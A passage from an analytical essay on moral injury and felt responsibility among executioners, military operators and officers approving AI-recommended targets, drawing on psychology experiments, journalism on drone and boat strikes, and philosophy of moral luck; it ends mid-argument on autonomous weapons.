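Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, tested the theory in prisons in three southern US states. They interviewed nearly 250 staff, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Some belonged to execution teams and others to support teams, who comfort the families of the victim and of the condemned prisoner. A comparison group of guards had no role in executions.

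The staff said how far they agreed with 19 statements. According to the Argentine newspaper La Nación, these included claims that the Bible teaches people to avenge murder and that executions today minimise suffering.

Execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on denying personal responsibility and on dehumanising prisoners. Support teams rejected such views, and uninvolved guards rejected them less firmly. Disengagement seems to depend mainly on whether someone has to help kill the prisoner. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary, that staff are more disengaged the closer they are to the execution, is too simple, because support staff are closer to it than uninvolved guards but were the least disengaged.

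However, Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, and he attributes this to their hearing victims' families describe the murders. Another explanation is that they had learned facts that made the death penalty seem more just to them.

The comparison between groups cannot show that the work caused the disengagement, because wardens may choose people already comfortable with executions, and uncomfortable people may avoid the job. Several statements measure support for the death penalty as much as disengagement. Someone who sincerely believes that murderers forfeit their right to life would agree with a statement saying so without having to silence his conscience. The denial of personal responsibility is better evidence for Bandura's theory, because a man who thought an execution was just would have less reason to insist that he had no part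 in it.

Michael Osofsky had begun this research as a teenager by interviewing 50 death-row staff at Angola prison in Louisiana. According to Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers*, he found that they saw themselves as professionals and valued treating prisoners as people. About 67 percent approved of the death penalty. Some said they stopped thinking about an execution once they left the prison, but many felt guilty and worried about their own salvation. Osofsky concluded that they moved on less completely than they believed. He also reported that the execution team had a divorce rate of about 75 percent, compared with 50 percent nationally. Other prison officers would have been a fairer comparison. His father was the prison's senior mental health consultant, so staff may have been careful about what they told him.

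### Orders and the sense of agency

Orders may also weaken an operator's sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome by one's own action. Asking people about it directly is unreliable because, as *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out, people who have hurt someone may claim that they felt little control in order to escape blame. Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist, and her colleagues therefore used an indirect measure. When people press a key on purpose and a tone follows, the time between the press and the tone seems shorter to them than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, moves their finger. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

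Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, recruited 36 women in groups of three. In each group, an "agent" sat at a keyboard opposite a "victim", and the third woman was the "commander". They swapped until everyone had played every role. On each of 60 trials, the agent pressed one of two keys. One key gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five euro cents, while the other did neither. A tone sounded 200 to 800 milliseconds after either key press, and the participants estimated the delay.

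In one condition, the agent chose freely and the commander only watched. In the other, the commander stood beside her and told her which key to press, and both earned money from each shock.

| Role | Average estimate of the gap | Felt responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent, obeying the commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander, giving the orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
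| Commander, only watching | 475 ms | – |

When agents acted under orders, they estimated the gap between their action and its result as 50 milliseconds longer on average, which suggests a weaker sense of agency, and they felt less than half as responsible. The commanders did not gain the sense of agency that the agents lost, since their estimates were practically the same whether they gave the orders or watched. Caspar and colleagues conclude that in a chain of command, nobody may fully feel that they caused the harm.

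That conclusion applies only to the time estimates, since the commanders said they felt highly responsible. It is hard to know which measure matters more for moral injury, but it is probably the stated responsibility, because guilt depends on what a person believes she did, and she may still believe it years after the sensation of the keypress is gone.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, ran a similar experiment with soldiers. Civilian students showed the usual drop in their sense of agency when they followed orders. Privates showed no drop. Neither did junior officer cadets, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Senior cadets showed a drop much as civilians did, which may mean that officer training restores the sense of agency. But senior and junior cadets did not differ significantly when choosing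 freely, so the evidence for this is thin.

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, added an intermediary role. Each participant decided on shocks in some rounds and passed on the experimenter's decision in others, and either a person or a robot then pressed the button. Participants' sense of agency was about the same in both roles, whether a person or a robot pressed the button. Brain regions linked to empathy were less active in both roles than in people who had given shocks themselves in an earlier experiment. However, the scans covered only 23 of 40 participants. The researchers excluded 12 for giving too few shocks to analyse, which left out many of those least willing to hurt anyone.

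Giving shocks in the 2018 laboratory experiment was very different from killing someone. The victims had agreed to the shocks and would get their own turn at the keyboard, the commander could not punish a refusal, and nobody reported distress afterwards. The time measure would also not work for a drone strike, because it stops registering differences when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action, and a missile can fly for much longer.

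Still, the experiments show that an order can change how people experience an act even when nothing compels them to obey and the victim is sitting across the table. A military order, backed by law and years of training, could plausibly have a stronger effect. But the experiments cannot show whether someone who feels 41 percent responsible at the time will feel less guilty ten years later.

### Does disengagement last?

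One executioner in the 2005 study reacted strongly to his first execution but not to the next few, as he became used to the work. His calm then began to trouble him. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said.

Later interviews suggest that others reach that point too. NPR reporters spoke to 26 current and former workers who had been involved in more than 200 executions for *Carrying out executions took a secret toll on workers* (2022). They included executioners, wardens, lawyers, a nurse and a journalist. Most reported serious mental or physical effects, though a few said they had volunteered and that the work hadn't bothered them much. Only one had received psychological support from the government. Across 13 states, none of those whose jobs had required them to watch executions still supported the death penalty.

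Craig Baxley executed ten people for South Carolina. At least two executioners were supposed to share the job of injecting the drugs, but he said that staff shortages often left him to do it alone. The death certificates list each death as a state-assisted homicide. "And the state was me," he told NPR. He had thought about suicide until shortly before the interview. Bandura's account would explain this well, because Baxley often had no colleague to share responsibility with and could not take comfort in the idea that the state had done it.

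In 1997, flames rose from the head of Pedro Medina during his execution in Florida's electric chair. The electrician looked to the warden, Ron McAndrew, for a decision, and McAndrew felt it was too late to stop. He said the stress of eight executions drove him to drink a bottle of Scotch a day. Twenty-five years later he still felt responsible for Medina's death, although a court had ordered it and another man operated the chair.

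The Death Penalty Information Center reports that a former South Carolina executioner killed himself and that two members of an execution team sued the state for pressuring them into the work without mental health support. The two who sued are considered permanently disabled because of PTSD and depression. This account may not be independent of NPR's reporting, since Chiara Eisner, who wrote the NPR article, had earlier investigated South Carolina's execution workers for a local newspaper.

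Angola's approval rate of 67 percent and NPR's figure of zero come from different people, so the gap between them doesn't show that disengagement wears off. Serving staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer, and former staff with regrets may be more likely to talk to a reporter. Nobody seems to have followed the same execution team from its first execution into retirement. In *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, Chiappetta and Johnson (2021) reanalysed three well-known publications about execution staff and concluded that execution procedures only partly protect the teams from stress. On this evidence, disengagement probably helps people get through the day of the execution, but it fails later for an unknown number of them.

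Disengagement can also fail because other people stop believing in the work. A member of an execution team told the researchers that national concern about the death penalty caused more stress than the executions.

### When the reasons turn out to be false

Suppose a pilot kills a man because her commander says he is planning attacks. She cannot check the intelligence, so she relies on the belief that the man is dangerous, which justifies the strike, and that people with lawful authority made the decision, which lets her pass responsibility to them. She loses the justification if she learns that he was a farmer, and she can no longer rely on their authority if she learns that the order was unlawful.

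If the commander made an honest mistake, the pilot may grieve without feeling betrayed. If he knew the truth or did not care to find out, he betrayed her in Shay's sense, and she has reason to feel angry at him as well as guilty.

Bennet Miller, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, described such a case to Philipps. His team followed an Afghan man whom "the customer" had identified as a leading Taliban financier. They watched him eat with his family and play with his children, and then the order came to kill him. A week later the same name was back on the strike list, and Miller realised that they had killed the wrong man. He said this happened twice more with other targets. The three errors damaged his trust in the intelligence. He felt trapped, became suicidal and went into hospital in 2019, after which the Air Force retired him on medical grounds.

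### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs through the Caribbean and, later, the eastern Pacific. The first attack, on 2 September, killed nine people. Two wounded survivors clung to the wreckage for nearly an hour and signalled for help, according to Philipps, before a second missile killed them.

The White House confirmed the second strike and called it self-defence. It said that Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the strike within his authority and the law, to destroy the boat and eliminate a threat, according to Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that military and civilian lawyers had approved the campaign, and he denied a report that he had ordered the killing of everyone on board. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress argued that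 the two survivors might still have been in the fight, according to CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*. Turse's (2025) *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* reports that Bradley consulted a senior military lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, before giving the order.

Critics cite the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a "clearly illegal" order. Legal experts in PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) said a second strike on survivors would have been a crime. One of them, the former Air Force lawyer Michael Schmitt, also doubted that the campaign was an armed conflict, according to TRT World's *Is US second strike on Venezuelan boat survivors lawful?*. Outside an armed conflict, lethal force requires an imminent threat to life.

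By June 2026 the United States had killed more than 210 people in more than 60 strikes on alleged drug boats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether commanders followed the usual targeting steps, but not whether the strikes are legal. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six more people, and the legality of the strikes is still disputed, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026).

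The people who carry out the strikes therefore have a justification that is disputed but not clearly discredited. An analyst who accepts the official account has no reason to feel that she did wrong. One who agrees with Schmitt may feel guilty about the strikes and betrayed by the officials who approved them. A day before the White House defended the second strike, President Trump said of it, "I wouldn't have wanted that", which may have felt like a betrayal to people who had helped carry it out.

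Philipps estimates that the strikes could affect hundreds of people, including linguists, analysts, drone crews and the staff who watch in operations centres. Peter Kilner, who taught ethics at the US military academy at West Point, told him that misgivings may come "much later, after everyone else has moved on". Moral injury among them is a reasonable prediction, but as of December 2025 no participant had spoken publicly, and nobody has published measurements of their mental health.

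### The Rafah ambulances

An Israeli drone operator, a reserve major using the pseudonym Nir, spoke about another disputed killing to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Eski İsrail askeri "Gazze’de İsrail ordusunun kimi isterse hedef alabildiğini" itiraf etti*. The left-wing Italian site Contropiano carries a long version of his account.

On 23 March 2025, Nir was watching screens at a base near Gaza when Israeli ground troops fired on a convoy of ambulances in Rafah. He says the ambulances were clearly recognisable and had their sirens on, and that soldiers shot medical workers one after another as they begged for their lives. Over the radio, he says, the troops first claimed 15 Hamas fighters, then 12, and finally three suspects. They buried the bodies and crushed the ambulances with an armoured bulldozer.

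The Israeli army said that the soldiers had misidentified the vehicles and called it a professional error. Its inquiry found serious failings in the incident, in which 15 rescue workers died, according to Slobodna Bosna's *IZRAELSKI OFICIR PROGOVORIO O GAZI* (2026). The military's chief prosecutor has since ordered a criminal investigation by the military police. Nir denies that anyone could have mistaken the ambulances for something else. n-tv's *Israelischer Drohnenpilot enthüllt, wie wahllos in Gaza getötet wurde* (2026) reports that his descriptions of possible war crimes match statements by Israeli intelligence personnel. He is a single anonymous witness, however, and the investigators may have evidence that he has not seen.

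Nir did not fire on the ambulances, so he had no act of his own there to regret. He says he was broken partly by the shooting and partly by how the troops behaved afterwards and what he then learned. The aftermath left him feeling that a whole system was carrying on as if nothing had happened. This is close to betrayal in Shay's sense, though he took more than a year to leave.

His earlier history fits the idea that a strong justification can hold back distress for a time. He had been struggling for years with assassinations and fatal mistakes. When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, his distress vanished, "or so I believed", and he volunteered within hours to protect soldiers and civilians. Later he began using drugs, had anxiety attacks and psychosis, and attacked his partner in his sleep. He now says he has PTSD and moral trauma. Because his troubles began long before Rafah, nobody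 can say how much the ambulance killings added to them.

### What refusing costs

Nir, an officer in charge of a strike cell, had the authority to refuse some attacks. When a commander moved the boundary of a military zone without telling Palestinians, Nir cancelled strikes on people who had walked across it. He says that colleagues also objected. The British sensor operator who saw a child on a bicycle could stop an attack too, because her rules required her to protect civilians. It is much more dangerous for a soldier to refuse a whole mission because she thinks it's illegal.

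American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. Courts presume that an order is lawful unless it plainly requires a crime. Brenner Fissell, a law professor, helps run the Orders Project, which connects troops with independent lawyers. Fissell told Philipps that someone who refuses an order will probably be charged immediately and might go to jail. A judge may decide months or years later that the soldier was right to refuse, but by then she has lost her job. In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. The Pentagon responded by investigating one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy officer.

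A soldier also can't easily leave. US rules on conscientious objection require her to oppose all war, so an objection to the boat strikes alone would not qualify. Refusing an order may not feel like a free choice. In the brain-imaging study *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone.

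Contractors and company employees can resign, and most of them risk dismissal rather than prison. The main differences under US law are these:

| | Soldier | Defence contractor's employee | Technology company's employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to obey | Criminal law, for lawful orders | Employment contract, though military law can apply to contractors in the field during some operations | Employment contract |
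| Likely cost of refusing | Charges, prison, end of career | Dismissal, perhaps the end of classified work | Dismissal, perhaps loss of shares not yet earned |
| Secrecy | Prison for leaking classified information | The same | Confidentiality agreement, plus criminal law if the work is classified |
| Protected reporting | To Congress or an inspector general | Also to certain other officials, with gaps for intelligence work | Depends on the state and the subject |

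These protections mainly cover people who report wrongdoing through approved channels, and they do not cover giving secrets to a newspaper. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, took classified documents about drone strikes while working for a contractor and gave them to a reporter. In a letter to the judge, he described his guilt over the strikes he had assisted. The judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison in 2021.

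Legal protection for company employees depends heavily on state law. California forbids employers to punish workers who refuse to break the law, but this does not cover refusing a task that is wrong but legal. Since January 2026 the state has also protected certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. That protection probably would not cover a reviewer who wanted to warn the police about one violent user. Employees who protest can also lose their jobs. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying that they had disrupted its offices.

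The freedom to resign may make moral injury less likely, because people can leave before they do something they will regret. But an engineer who could have found another job within a month will find it harder than a soldier would to tell herself that she had no choice. Both effects are inferences, since no survey has compared moral injury in people who could and could not resign. Resigning is also harder for some people than for others. A content moderator in Manila who supports her parents on her wages can resign too, but she risks much more by doing so than an engineer in San Francisco does.

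## Felt responsibility when a machine recommends the decision

Operators have to live with their decisions, and decision-support software makes it harder to say which decisions are theirs. Suppose software picks a target, attaches the evidence and puts the file at the top of a queue, and an officer clicks "approve". Her click matters, but most of the work of choosing the target was done before she saw the file. She may feel far more or far less responsible than she is.

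### Four kinds of responsibility

Nina, the invented officer who approves or rejects targets, receives a file on a man whom the software has identified as a bomb-maker. The software has merged the phone records of two men with the same name, and nothing in the file reveals the mistake. Nina approves the strike, which kills a teacher. Whether she is responsible depends on what "responsible" means.

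| Kind of responsibility | Question | Nina's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Did her action help to bring about the death? | Yes, because the strike needed her approval |
| Moral | Does she deserve blame? | Probably not, if she could not have spotted the error |
| Legal | Can a court or her superiors punish her? | It depends on what the rules required her to check |
| Felt | How responsible does she feel? | Nobody can tell from the facts of the strike |

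Devitt's longer list also includes role responsibility, which concerns whose duty it was to do something. An overseer has this responsibility before anything goes wrong, because it is part of her job description.

Devitt's standard for blame requires both knowledge and control. Nina had control in the sense that she could have rejected the file, but that was of little use because nothing she knew gave her a reason to reject it.

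Not knowing about an error does not always excuse the person who approved it. Devitt, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, distinguishes recklessness from negligence. Nina is reckless if she knows that the software often confuses people with the same name and approves the file without checking, and negligent if the manual warns of the problem but she never thought to look. In the original case she is neither, but she may still feel terrible.

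### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a similar case in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck". A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab would be horrified too, but the driver will feel something the passenger does not, because he was the one who hit the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. It often comes with a wish to make amends, even when nothing could make up for the loss. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he could not have prevented the death, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and went back to work.

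The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams, gave a version in which the driver has neglected his brakes. If no child steps into the road, he is guilty of poor maintenance and perhaps gets a fine. If a child does, people blame him for a death, although he was equally careless in both cases. This is moral luck, where people judge someone partly on things he did not control. Nina is closer to Williams's driver. A colleague who skips the required checks and happens to approve only correct targets is like Nagel's driver when no child steps out.

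Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it matches the facts, as fear fits a real danger and guilt fits a wrong one has actually done. By this standard Nina's guilt does not fit, but agent-regret does, since it requires only that she helped to kill the teacher and that his death is terrible. A chaplain who tells her that she did nothing wrong may be right and still fail to comfort her, because her regret does not depend on having done wrong. She risks moving from "I helped to kill him" to "I am the kind of person who kills innocent people", the step that the 2009 model of moral injury associates with lasting shame.

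In harder cases, guilt may fit even though nobody should blame the operator. Suppose Nina approves a lawful strike on a commander who is about to attack a town, knowing that his driver, a civilian, will probably die too. Her decision may be justified, but the driver had a claim not to be killed and she knowingly overrode it, so it seems right for her to feel that she owes his family something. The philosopher Susan Wolf goes further and argues that it is a virtue, rather like generosity, to be willing to answer for more of the consequences of one's actions than others could demand. A critic could reply that this is only agent-regret, and that philosophers should not add to soldiers' suffering by encouraging them to feel guilty. The critic is probably right about most cases like the teacher's, but Nina's is different because she knew about the driver when she decided.

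Williams thought people could feel agent-regret only about their own actions or, at most, actions in which they saw themselves as participants. Whether an approver sees herself as a participant may depend partly on what the software lets her do.

### One option or six

To test this, Faas, Uth and colleagues recruited 280 people online for *Don't blame me* (2026) and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, an alert sounded for a problem such as bad weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

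One group could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, one of the remaining actions always saved the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. The participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". They gave similar ratings for the AI system and its developer.

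People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had known less about it. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference.

The abstract states that judgements about the AI and the developer did not change between the groups. For the developer this matches the results, but for the AI it does not. The results report a significant effect on the AI's rating and a significant difference between the groups with one and six options, though the text does not say which group held the AI more responsible. The effect was also much smaller than the effect on people's own responsibility. Faas and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers and compares the groups. Dividing its statistic, H, by the number of participants minus one gives a rough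 measure of how much of the variation in ranks the groups account for:

Own responsibility: 98.87 / 273 ≈ 0.36, or 36 percent

The AI's responsibility: 11.35 / 273 ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent

People with one option took less of the blame themselves, but it is unclear who or what they blamed instead, so it would be wrong to cite the study as evidence that they shifted it to the machine.

The crash on the last flight was unavoidable in every group, so a participant with six options had no more power to save the drone than a participant with one, though she could not know that. She felt more responsible because she had made a choice, even though it made no difference. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer overseers "pseudo-choices". Such choices could leave an overseer feeling guilty about a harm she could not have prevented.

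Participants with one option could also refuse it, but they rejected everything in only 22 of about 700 decisions, or 3 percent. They had little reason to refuse, since rejecting every action would not have saved the drone. By contrast, an officer who can only approve or decline a target can prevent the strike by declining. The experiment also differed from combat in that nobody was hurt. Its main measure of felt responsibility was a single statement, which participants answered immediately afterwards.

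*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same 274 people. Those given one option made better decisions, which was inevitable because the AI had removed every wrong answer. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten flights. An overseer in such a job might feel less guilt after a failure but be more likely to burn out, though this is an inference from a session of about 40 minutes.

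### Telling a computer what to do

An approver often starts something that a machine then finishes. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two small online experiments on this situation, using the same kind of time estimates that Caspar used with electric shocks. In the second experiment, which had usable data from 47 people, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. In some rounds they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

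Participants underestimated the time between their keypress and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, which suggests they felt they had made the computer speak. They did not underestimate the time between the voice and the movement, even when they had chosen the direction. But when the researchers asked them directly, most of those who had chosen the direction said they had caused the movement. After pressing the space bar, most said they had not.

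People therefore seem to have felt immediate agency only as far as the computer's reply, but their later judgement of agency included the result if their instruction was specific. If this also applies to weapons, approving an attack on a named man in a particular house might feel like nothing at the time, but the officer might still conclude afterwards that she killed him. Pressing "continue" on a batch of targets would be more like pressing the space bar, so she might be less likely to reach that conclusion.

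The evidence for that is thin. Neither the voice nor the movement was the participant's own action, so it is not very surprising that the perceived time between them did not shorten. A more serious problem is that people who could choose the direction chose to win points 99 percent of the time, so the study has almost no cases in which someone gave a specific instruction and got a bad result. Those are the cases that matter for moral injury, and people may accept responsibility for winning ten points more readily than for causing a death.

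*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* measured how people assigned responsibility for a legal decision described in a short text. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 when the AI was barely involved to 4.44 and then 3.87 as the AI's involvement grew. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Faas and colleagues found no such gradual decline between six options and two. The difference may arise because the texts told readers how much authority the human had at each level. The readers also had not made the decision themselves, so they had nothing of their own to regret.

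### When people ignore the machine

A recommendation cannot take much responsibility away from someone who pays no attention to it. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether vision software would affect decisions to shoot. The Australian Army funded the work. Eighty-one trainee officers watched filmed scenes and aimed a simulated remote gun with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past friendly forces. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

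Some clips carried boxes and labels like those AI software adds to video, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. The object in the stranger's hands mattered a great deal in the series with the camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper footage the trainees were right about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera.

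Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes more than unfamiliar software. The researchers had also told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It measured decisions but not feelings, so it cannot show whether trainees who saw a wrong label would have felt less to blame for a wrongful shot.

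The trainees could check a label by looking at the stranger's hands, but Nina cannot check the software's work that way because she sees a conclusion drawn from thousands of phone records. People may defer more when the evidence is unclear. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes simulated drone strikes in which participants decided whether ambiguous images showed enemies or civilians. They could then change their answers after an AI agent gave them feedback, but they did not know that the feedback was random.

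Advice on a moral question can be hard to resist too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended sacrificing the civilians to keep total deaths as low as possible, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

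No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the result suggests another way advice could trouble an operator. If she followed the first recommendation in a real war, she might later wonder whether she had ever believed in the decision or had simply agreed with the last adviser she heard.

### Who takes the blame

Other people's reactions also affect how responsible an operator feels. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the person nearest to a failed automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a moral crumple zone that protects the technology, because people blame the operator and still believe that the system works.

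One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and the reading they relied on was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have cooled the core. Managers had neglected a filter problem for weeks, and the designers had built a control room that hid what was happening. Newspapers still reported human error as the main cause.

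Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to two pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilots the specified time to take over. Elish points out that this made the pilots the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

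Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already established that the manufacturer was at fault. She also notes that patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign that the machine had malfunctioned. An operator seems most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and she appears to have had a chance to step in. Anyone assigned to oversee a machine will appear to have had that chance, because stepping in is her job.

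Elish does not claim that the operators and pilots made no mistakes, and her cases cannot show how much of the blame they deserved. She also does not measure how being blamed affected them. The survey of Fukushima workers is better evidence on that point. It found that workers who had been targets of slurs were more distressed.

### Cooked apples

Armed forces often attribute the killing of civilians to a few "bad apples", who kill on purpose, or "mad apples", who can no longer make sound decisions. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for conscientious people whose institution has put them in a position where almost anyone would eventually fail.

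Her main example is a civilian one. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The year before, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, who had to stay alert for hundreds of miles in a car that seldom made mistakes. Psychologists have known since studying British radar operators in the 1940s that people miss more signals the longer they watch. The car sounded an alert a fifth of a second before the impact, and the driver had been looking at her phone.

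Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Devitt writes that a judge found her solely liable, which is not quite accurate. She was partly at fault, since she could have watched the road, but Uber could have predicted that a driver in her position would eventually look away.

The military example is less clear-cut. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The aircraft's equipment had directed the crew to an empty field, so they searched for a building that matched a description and picked the hospital. Devitt objects that the military punished individuals while nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the system that misled them. But the military punished a general as well as the aircrew, so the blame did not fall only on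 those nearest the weapon.

Devitt arranges operators' reactions on a scale modelled on Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. At one end is moral disengagement, in which the operator feels too little responsibility. In the middle is moral engagement, in which she feels responsible for what she does. At the other end is moral injury, in which she takes on more responsibility than her part in a large system warrants. Devitt thinks AI could cause moral injury in two ways. The operator may become what Devitt calls an extreme moral witness, who sees the target's humanity so intensely that killing him conflicts with her beliefs, or she may become a moral crumple zone.

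The scale is useful because it treats too little guilt as a problem as well as too much. Participants given one option in the drone experiment moved towards disengagement, while those who felt responsible for an unavoidable crash moved towards the other end. But moral injury can also occur elsewhere on the scale, so "excessive responsibility" would be a safer label for the end opposite disengagement. Someone who approves a strike she knows to be wrong may be injured because she correctly judges that she is responsible, and someone whose commander betrayed her may feel little responsibility but great anger.

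### A thousand recommendations

Nina's approval of the strike on the teacher was a single mistake, and someone could eventually tell her about it. Decision support can also produce so many errors that nobody traces them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, each naming one man, and 10 percent are wrong. Nina catches 30 percent of the errors. For simplicity, assume she never rejects a correct recommendation.

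- Wrong recommendations: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100
- Errors she catches: 100 × 0.30 = 30
- Errors she approves: 100 − 30 = 70
- All approvals: 1,000 − 30 = 970
- Chance that any one approval was wrong: 70 / 970 ≈ 7.2 percent

Nina has saved 30 people, which is a good reason to have her there. She has also approved the killing of 70 men who should not have been on the list, but she doesn't know which 70. She therefore can't write to their families, as Williams's driver could write to the parents of the child he hit. She also might not know which event to name as her worst on a moral injury questionnaire.

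Whether Nina is to blame depends on whether she knows the error rate. If nobody has told her, she can reasonably assume each file is sound. Once she knows that about one in fourteen of her approvals is wrong, she can no longer claim complete ignorance, although she still cannot tell which ones. Her commander is in a worse moral position because he knew the rate when he adopted the software, and he decides how long she may spend on each file. If AI started the attacks and Nina only monitored them, as the new US targeting doctrine foresees, the same 70 men would die because she failed to object.

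The invented figures resemble some reported ones. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew from a sample check that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. They also said that early in the war the army let them adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and handled dozens a day. At that speed, one officer could go through Nina's 1,000 files in about five and a half hours.

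The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Both sides could be right about the rules, since officers under pressure may not follow them. But the accounts of what Lavender does contradict each other, and no independent body has published an audit that would settle the matter. The 37,000 figure does not count people killed, so 10 percent of it is not a death toll.

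If the officers' account is accurate, they had little of the knowledge that blame requires, but they knew they lacked it, which makes their position worse than Nina's in the case of the teacher. The law of war requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and 20 seconds is hard to defend as meeting that standard unless the attack is extremely urgent. The people who set the pace and accepted the error rate would bear more of the blame than the officers who kept to that pace.

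One of Abraham's sources, who said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, told him, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He was passing responsibility to software much as execution staff pass it to judges and juries, and some of those staff found that the relief did not last. Unlike an executioner, who knows the name of everyone he has killed, an officer who approved dozens of targets a day may know only that some of the dead should not have been on the list.

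## Would autonomous weapons spare people moral injury?

According to the officers, someone still had to approve each target with Lavender. An autonomous weapon would choose its own targets once someone had activated it, so nobody would have to approve a particular death. If the injury comes from approving targets and firing, such weapons might protect people from it.

### The protection argument

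Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, in *A Taste of Armageddon*, ask whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines for this reason. The argument they examine runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing in combat puts the people who do it at risk of moral injury.
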